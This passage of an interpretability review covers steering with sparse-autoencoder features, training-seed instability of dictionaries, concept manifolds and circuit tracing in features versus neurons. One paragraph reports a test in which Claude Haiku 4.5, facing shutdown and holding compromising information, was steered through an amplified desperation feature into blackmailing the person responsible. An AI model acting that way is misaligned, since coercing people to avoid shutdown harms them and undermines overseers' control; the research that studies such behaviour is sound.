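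The size of the push matters because feature directions overlap. Suppose a later layer reads some other property along a direction u, which has an overlap of 0.1 with the bridge feature's direction v, where both have length one. Adding cv to the state changes the reading along u by 0.1c. This error is at most a tenth of the bridge feature's maximum when c is within the feature's normal range, but it equals that maximum when c is ten times the maximum. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, have directions close to the bridge feature's. A large push therefore probably affects how later layers read them too, and some of the steered behaviour may come from those features.

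In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that neighbours matter for steering in general. They measured how crowded the dictionary is around each feature's direction and used this to predict how hard they would have to push the feature to get a fixed effect. The rank correlations reached 0.546 in absolute value, though the relationship was weaker in deep layers. In one model, crowding predicted whether a feature would steer at all, but not how much force the responsive features needed. A feature's effect under steering seems to depend partly on its surroundings, though a correlation can't show that the neighbours carry the effect.

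The nearest available evidence on whether the bridge feature would do anything at a normal strength comes from a smaller model. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the demo with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. The highest activation on record for that feature was 4.77. Louapre added the feature's direction to the model's state at a range of strengths and used another language model to grade the answers. Below a strength of about 5, the steered model behaved almost exactly like the original. The best strength was 8.5, a little under twice the recorded maximum, and at slightly higher strengths the answers broke down into repetition.

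In that experiment, the feature had almost no effect on unrelated prompts anywhere in its normal range. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large values are necessary because their method raises one feature alone, when several related features would normally be active with it. If so, raising the related features together should help. Louapre tried this with eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers and found only a marginal improvement. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because it covers one concept in one model and the eight features may not be the ones that normally act together.

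### Other directions and missing ablations

Like any stimulation experiment, steering may trigger a behaviour through something that doesn't normally produce it. One way to check is to test whether other directions steer equally well. Templeton and colleagues informally compared seven features that steered successfully with directions computed from a few examples. For each feature, they took one or two examples with the relevant property and one or two without it, then subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The resulting direction steered about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five.

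This mildly favors features, since a rough direction for the same topic usually wasn't enough. But the rough directions came from very few examples, and the researchers say that directions built from more data might match or outperform features. The bridge feature was not among the seven.

The more important missing experiment is ablation, which means setting the feature to zero. Zero is within the feature's normal range, and ablating the feature on an input that activates it tests whether the model was relying on it. Templeton and colleagues report such experiments for other features. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals,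 Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, ablating the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect, which makes sense because that question doesn't depend on the state.

They admit that this example is somewhat cherry-picked. But it is better evidence than the bridge demo that features are parts of the mechanism, because it involves ordinary activity on an ordinary input, and the features' importance changes with the question. It also shows that activation alone is a poor guide to a feature's importance. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was 0.12.

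Templeton and colleagues report no ablation of the bridge feature. The result would be hard to predict, because the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" also activates separate features for the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases that contain "Golden Gate", the word "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. If the model could still write about the bridge without the bridge feature, these other features might be compensating for its loss. Removing the features in combination would help to show whether the others were compensating or the bridge feature was irrelevant.

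### Features that respond but do not steer

Many features respond to a property but do little to produce it in the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes these roles with two scores. Both use the list of words that a feature's direction would promote if it were fed straight into the model's final output step. The input score measures how well the words that activate the feature match this list, and the output score measures how well the list matches the feature's actual effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the topic.

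This helps to explain a dispute about how well SAE features steer models. On the AxBench benchmark in 2025, they steered worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better results by choosing features more carefully. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, discarded those with low output scores, and tuned the strength for each feature separately. The chosen features came close to LoRA, a method that retrains a small set of added weights, but a plain instruction in the prompt still worked better. This ranking matters more for controlling a model than for deciding whether features are parts of its mechanism, because a component that normally works together with others may steer poorly on its own.

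Researchers at Anthropic have since looked at why similar features behave differently. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) begin with a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. It activates two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote words for green. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what a network's layers compute. Inhibiting one feature changed the model's answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect.

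The difference lay in which later features each one connects to. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections by strength, weighted by how the connected features tend to be active together. The first feature fed into features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, while the second fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green". The researchers reasoned that the first feature should matter if someone asked for the numerical code, and inhibiting it did change the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

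They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information about them. The score is the correct feature's position in the ranking, rescaled so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
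|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The downstream features therefore improve the prediction, but it is still poor, and ten groups are too few to say much about features in general. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

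The same method picked out a feature in a more serious setting, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that learns it will be shut down and has compromising information about the person responsible. The model normally recognized the situation as a test and refused to use the information. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature led the model to blackmail the person, while amplifying the others did not.

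Unlike the bridge demo, these experiments give a partial account of the path from the feature to the output. They also suggest that the usual way of naming features is unreliable, since the label "green" fitted both features equally well but did not show what each one did.

### Six levels of claim

In their survey, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim that researchers make about features, numbered L1 to L6. They warn that a higher level doesn't always imply the lower ones. For example, a researcher may be able to read a feature's value without having recovered its true direction. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the bridge feature.

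| Level | Claim | Evidence for the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The layer carries information about the feature's value | Strong, from text in several languages and from images |
| L2, accessibility | A stated type of readout recovers the value to a set accuracy | Partial, because weak activations are unspecific and the rate of misses is unknown |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the feature's true direction | Open, because nobody knows the true directions in this model |
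| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the layer's state | None from steering, which kept the unexplained remainder in place |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Half, because behaviour changes but no one has traced the pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts new results, inside the model and in its behaviour | Slight, because the label predicted the topic of the steered text but nothing more exact |

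The green features do better at the sixth level, at least on one prompt. Goel and colleagues used an account of the first feature's connections to correctly predict when inhibiting it would matter. To run a comparable test on the bridge feature, researchers would name two similar questions, one whose answer should change when the feature is removed and one whose answer should not.

The bridge feature therefore passes the top-down half of mutual manipulability convincingly, at least for strong activations. It passes the bottom-up half in a weaker sense, since a very large increase in its activation makes the model write about the bridge. This shows that later layers can respond to this direction in a way that fits its label, but not that the model relies on the feature when it writes about the bridge normally. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had "identified the parts of the model involved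 in its existing capabilities", but acknowledged in the same announcement that researchers still had to find the circuits in which the features take part. The acknowledgement seems closer to what the evidence supports. The bridge feature is a good candidate for a part, but how it operates is still unknown.

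## Dictionaries trained more than once on the same model

The bridge feature is one entry in one dictionary, and every dictionary is trained from random initial weights. If a latent is a good estimate of something in the model, a second run from different initial weights should produce it again. Repeating the training is therefore an easy way to apply Wimsatt's criterion of robustness, but the test is weak because both runs use the same method.

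### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this test to three families of language model. They trained SAEs on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in the other.

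The latents in a dictionary come in no particular order, so they have to be paired before the shared ones can be counted. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in the first SAE its own partner in the second and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. They did the pairing twice, once with the encoder's directions, which determine when a latent activates, and once with the decoder's, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Most pairs were either close or nearly unrelated, so the exact threshold probably matters less than one might expect.

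The overlap varies a lot with dictionary size. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Shi and colleagues cite two GPT-2 dictionaries with only 3,072 latents each, where 94% of the latents in one had a similar decoder direction in the other. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap and that letting more latents be active at once reduced it.

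The overlap also varies with the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs use the training formula given earlier, with its penalty on activity. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token. In JumpReLU SAEs, each latent has its own learned threshold. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference by estimating how often each latent reappears when the training is repeated. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table gives their results for one layer of GPT-2 and dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

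| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The language model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the method. The ReLU SAE is the most consistent across training runs but gives the worst reconstruction. A method can be consistent because it has found something in the model or because its training objective allows few other solutions, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

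Latents without a counterpart may still be meaningful. In one pair of runs, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only a description of this latent could predict fairly well which texts would activate it. The latent's partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

The disagreement between runs seems unlikely to come entirely from each run finding a different subset of one long list of real features. If it did, latents that appear in only one run should become rare as researchers add runs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The decline fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero, though nine runs are too few to say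 where it levels off.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of pieces that can't be divided further. They ran two experiments using GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

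The first method, called stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now includes it twice, so the latent should replace the most similar latents instead of being added to them. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that the SAE with 768 latents lacked, where the most similar directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, with no close match for 657 of the 1,536 latents.

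The second experiment tested whether latents can be divided. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two to describe a blue square, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a single latent describes the blue square. Because training rewards sparsity, a larger dictionary may learn the nine combinations even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

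Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of the language model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the other SAE's 49,152 latents. It described a latent for Albert Einstein with entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It described a latent for the Android operating system with entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

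These examples are suggestive, but the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Shi and colleagues also point out that it analyzed only the dictionary's directions, without testing activations or interventions. The Einstein direction resembles a sum of other directions, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them. Even if it did, the Einstein latent could still be a part, because a part can have parts of its own, as a heart valve does. It is harder to defend calling latents parts when the level of division depends on a dictionary size that the researcher chose, and the method provides no way to tell which size matches the model's own operations.

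### Random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe each latent, then checked how well the description predicted which tokens activate it. A randomized network has learned nothing, so its latents should score lower on a good test than a trained network's.

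In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control, which gave every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred. This suggests that a random network may pass on much of the sparse structure already present in text, where most words are absent from most sentences. If a latent responds to one word, a description that names the word will be accurate, whether or not the network does anything useful with it.

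Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each latent. In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few, while the later layers of the trained networks had latents that responded to a wider range. So SAEs do capture something that comes from training, but the usual description score is a poor way to detect it.

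Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In their most successful control, each decoder direction had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting direction. On one layer of the model Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the accuracy of descriptions, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of causal editing, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs 0.72. This test transfers selected latent values from one city's name to another's and checks whether the model then changes the country but not the language.

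A cosine of 0.8 allows very little freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any of their 73,728 latents being able to reach a randomly chosen direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The features of a trained model are not random directions, so this figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it makes it hard to believe that the restricted SAEs scored well by finding the true directions. They may instead have learned to select useful combinations from a very large stock of nearly random directions.

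Shi and colleagues list some limits of these results. The thresholds and encoders in the restricted SAEs were still trained, so the controls were only partly random. On two other layers, the causal editing scores of trained and control SAEs were all near 0.5, so the test couldn't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there. And in an experiment on a known circuit in GPT-2, SAEs with fully random decoder directions did much worse than trained ones. The controls are therefore stronger evidence against certain scores than against SAEs themselves.

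Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

### Which latents come back

Because frequency matters so much, stable latents, which recur across seeds, should be active more often than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Stable latents were active on about 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. To make the comparison fair, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one and measured the effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage.

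Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

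Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The descriptions of individual latents could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. This is probably the best evidence that agreement between seeds depends on the trained weights. If the text and the network's architecture were enough to make the runs agree, the runs should also have agreed on the random network.

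The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same directions from one run to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. To show that this can happen, they built an artificial example with 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the runs did recover the plane they lay in. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

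### One curve, several sets of latents

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same thing. Suppose a model represents hue as a point on a circle in a plane of its activation space. One SAE could cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, because any point in the plane is a sum of non-negative amounts of the two nearest directions. Another SAE could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both reconstruct every hue exactly, and if all hues are equally common, both have the same average activity, so their training loss is the same. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matching latents.

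Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, develop this idea for curved structures in general, which they call manifolds. They distinguish two ways an SAE can capture a manifold. A small, fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the whole manifold, or many latents can tile the manifold, each responding to a small region. They found that SAEs tend to mix the two. Several tilings may be equally good, which would explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents. It would also explain some failures of steering, because pushing along one latent moves the model's state off the manifold instead of along it.

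The most detailed example of such a structure comes from Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025). *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. None of these numbers is given in its input.

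Gurnee and colleagues describe the model's count of characters in four ways:

- As latents, from a relative of the SAE called a crosscoder. Ten of them respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65, and usually two or three are active at once.
- As a subspace. The researchers averaged the model's state for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages.
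- As a curve. Within the six dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting line, and the position along it gives the count.
- As 150 probes, one for each possible count, which the researchers trained to read the count from the model's state.

The ten latents reproduce the curve well, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. None of the four descriptions is false, so the question is which best fits what the model does with the count.

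The researchers mostly intervened on the subspace. When they deleted it, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. In a line of 42 characters, they also replaced the average state for 42 with the average for other counts, changing only the subspace's six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The substituted values came from ordinary text, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the Golden Gate Bridge demo, which pushed one latent to ten times its observed maximum.

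One operation that uses the count is also fairly well understood. Certain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, compare the current count with the line width. The width has a similar curve, and a head's weights rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so that the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space remaining. The same operation can be described by listing how each count latent interacts with each width latent, but the list is long and obscures that the operation is a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

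However, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, which doesn't support the idea that dictionaries cut up a curve arbitrarily. Gurnee and colleagues call the division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line gives the latents a fixed point from which to develop. Hue has no such starting point, so its latents might vary more. Some splitting occurred even in the count, where three latents covered roughly the same range but responded differently to the width of the line. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in other models, and notes that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting.

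### Is the subspace a better candidate for a part?

Agreement between two runs is weak evidence unless they started from different points. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs partly reflect their common origin. Even with different seeds, the shared training formula could bias every run in the same way, for example by favouring a single latent for blue squares. The result from the random version of GPT-2 shows that the method doesn't produce such agreement on every network, but it doesn't rule out this shared bias.

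Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are about as likely to agree as any two runs could be, so if a latent appears in one but not the other, its exact direction depends a good deal on chance. Researchers shouldn't treat such a latent as a part of the mechanism just because one dictionary contains it and it has a convincing description. It may still reflect something real, such as a rare feature that other runs had no room for or one section of a curve that they divided differently.

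If the latents change between training runs and the subspace stays the same, the subspace looks like the better candidate for a part of the mechanism. This seems right for the character count. The six-dimensional subspace passes tests of deletion and substitution at normal values, and the attention heads perform an identifiable operation on the curve inside it.

The recurring subspaces in GPT-2 are much weaker candidates. The unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Subspaces of that size overlap heavily by chance, since a random one would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction. Gerasimov and colleagues found a closer match than chance, but a subspace covering more than half of a layer's dimensions localizes very little, and nobody has shown that it performs an operation. It probably contains many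 smaller structures, which researchers would have to separate before assigning a role to any of them.

Random controls are a problem for groups of latents as well as for single ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the five most relevant latents together could identify a property such as sentiment or programming language. The best controls came within 3–8% of the trained SAEs' scores, which the researchers take as evidence against the view that latents are meaningful in groups. That conclusion seems too strong, because five latents chosen to predict a label need not span a subspace that the model uses. But the result does mean that a proposed subspace needs to be tested with interventions like those Gurnee and colleagues performed, because a good score for reading a property from it isn't enough.

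Subspaces also raise the problem of parthood, because they can overlap just as directions can. Gurnee and colleagues say that deleting a subspace could in general damage unrelated features that share it. They think the risk is smaller for the character count, because the model uses that subspace on nearly every token, which leaves less opportunity for other features to share it.

The best candidate for a part therefore seems to vary by case. A stable latent that affects the model's output is a reasonable candidate by itself, and about half of the latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries were stable. For a continuous quantity like the character count, the subspace or the curve is better, because that is what the later operation acts on. More independent evidence would have to come from a method that doesn't train a dictionary, such as tracing the same behaviour through individual neurons.

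## One reasoning circuit found in learned features and in neurons

Researchers can check a circuit found with a trained dictionary by looking for it again without one. They have come close to this for a small reasoning task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Given Dallas, a model can work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, Austin, or it may have memorized the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the task through learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Arora and colleagues later traced it through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model.

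### Replacing neurons with features

In these models, the neurons sit in MLP layers, which process the information at each position in the text, while attention moves information between positions. Anthropic's method, described in detail in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), replaces the neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, the transcoder learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, so its features are closer to operations than SAE latents are.

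Each feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer and outputs that sum if it exceeds a threshold, or zero otherwise. The feature can add to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one, so a single feature can replace computation that the original model spreads over several layers. Training rewards accurate outputs and few active features, much as it does for an SAE. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

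The result is a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy's top choice matched the original's half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the difference between the two models to the copy as error terms. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This would happen however bad the features were, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

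With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a Texas feature receives 3 from a Dallas feature, 1 from a feature for the word "state" and 0.5 from an error term. The total of 4.5 exceeds the feature's threshold of 2, so its activation is 4.5, with two-thirds coming from the Dallas feature and one-ninth from the error term.

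An attribution graph maps all these contributions, from the prompt to the predicted word. Even a short prompt can have millions of them, so the researchers delete the least important parts. With their usual settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the simplified graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote saying "Austin". The researchers conclude that the model does reason in two steps here, though it also uses shortcuts.

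Because the graph describes the copy, the researchers tested it on the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the say-a-capital features. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the say-a-capital features but had little effect on the Texas features. The model named the capitals of other states when the Dallas features were inhibited, and gave answers that were not capitals when the say-a-capital features were inhibited.

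Some of this agreement is automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered features in place up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the effects on other features must match the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. The features never fall below zero naturally, so setting them to negative values is also a stronger intervention than ablating them.

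Swapping the state was a better test. The researchers repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The researchers could predict an exact word here, whereas they could predict only the topic of the steered text from the label on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Their prediction would be correct only if the rest of the circuit looked up the capital of whichever state it received. This is good evidence that the Texas features carry the intermediate result.

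The graph is weaker evidence about how the model gets from one result to the next. Attention has to carry information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. The graph includes that information but doesn't explain why the model attends to "Dallas", because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. The error terms also have no incoming contributions, so nobody can trace an effect back through them. The Dallas prompt was also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

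### The same task in neurons

Arora and colleagues needed to estimate how much each neuron contributes without testing every one. A standard approach is to multiply a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. In a purely linear network, these products add up to the output. Nonlinear functions break this property, so Arora and colleagues used RelP, a method that restores it by treating part of each function as a constant.

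For example, Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is about 0.88, so the function gives 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is about 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives a credit of 2.18, which is more than the function's output. RelP holds σ at 0.88, so the credit is exactly 1.76. Each neuron then multiplies this value by a second weighted sum. For a product such as 3 × 4 = 12, the gradient method would credit 12 to each factor, or 24 in total, so RelP halves both credits. These approximations affect only which neurons the method picks, and the researchers tested their circuits on the unaltered model.

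They compared neurons with SAE latents on subject–verb agreement, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the units by their credit, kept the highest as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. The circuit is faithful if the preference survives. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, this should destroy the preference. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores for both faithfulness and completeness.

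Circuits made of SAE latents were no sparser than circuits made of neurons for the same accuracy. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the baseline was the output of the MLP layer, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from those outputs, and switching from an older attribution method to RelP closed the rest of the gap. Sparsity was one of the main reasons for preferring learned features, so this result weakens the case for them, at least for the public set of SAEs they tested. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error.

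A short list of neurons can still have complicated connections. When the researchers kept only the strongest connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

For the capital task, they wrote 50 questions and traced them in the Instruct version of the model. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for importance. They picked out 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The labels are approximate, since one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

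The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer, so those neurons may not have the role that their descriptions suggest.

On all 50 questions, they also varied the activation of one neuron in the say-a-capital group between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The range includes a true ablation and stays fairly close to the neuron's normal activity, and the error is what we would expect if the step from state to capital had failed. This is probably the clearest case so far of a single component with an identifiable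 operation.

### What the agreement is worth

The two studies looked at different models, so they are not independent detections of one circuit. If the features in Claude were misleading, finding good neurons in Llama would not reveal it. Their agreement is better evidence that language models tend to solve this task in two steps than that either set of components is correct.

The match between the groups is also less striking given that Arora and colleagues already knew the six categories and chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. Both methods fix the attention patterns and add up linear contributions, so they could miss the same things. Tracing the same prompts in one model with both kinds of unit would be a better test. This seems feasible, since Ameisen and colleagues say that their procedure also works with neurons in place of transcoder features. Neurons would have the clear advantage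 of not depending on the random seed of a second network.

### Do most neurons have one job?

The neurons in the Dallas circuit could be doing unrelated work on other inputs. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons don't do unrelated work on different inputs. He had helped find the image-model circuit that researchers first presented as an example of superposition, and he now thinks they misread it.

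Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in recent models can be negative as well as positive, so a neuron with one job per pole may have two jobs. Even so, the estimate differs greatly from a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues, in which the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

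Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single job. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as ordinary generalization, but another researcher might count two jobs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards for a unit with a single meaning, such as a coherent set of inputs, a short description or a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another.

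For localization, the causal role matters most. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, traced what drives each neuron and what later components do with its output. It found that most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some served several unrelated roles.

Tigges and colleagues also found that most neuron activity hardly matters. The model they studied sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. But they left one always-active block untouched. Counting that block, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

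That reply also applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest, although these were a smaller share of the model's neurons. So even if nearly every neuron has one job, fully explaining one prediction may require describing a great many jobs. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai planned to test separately.

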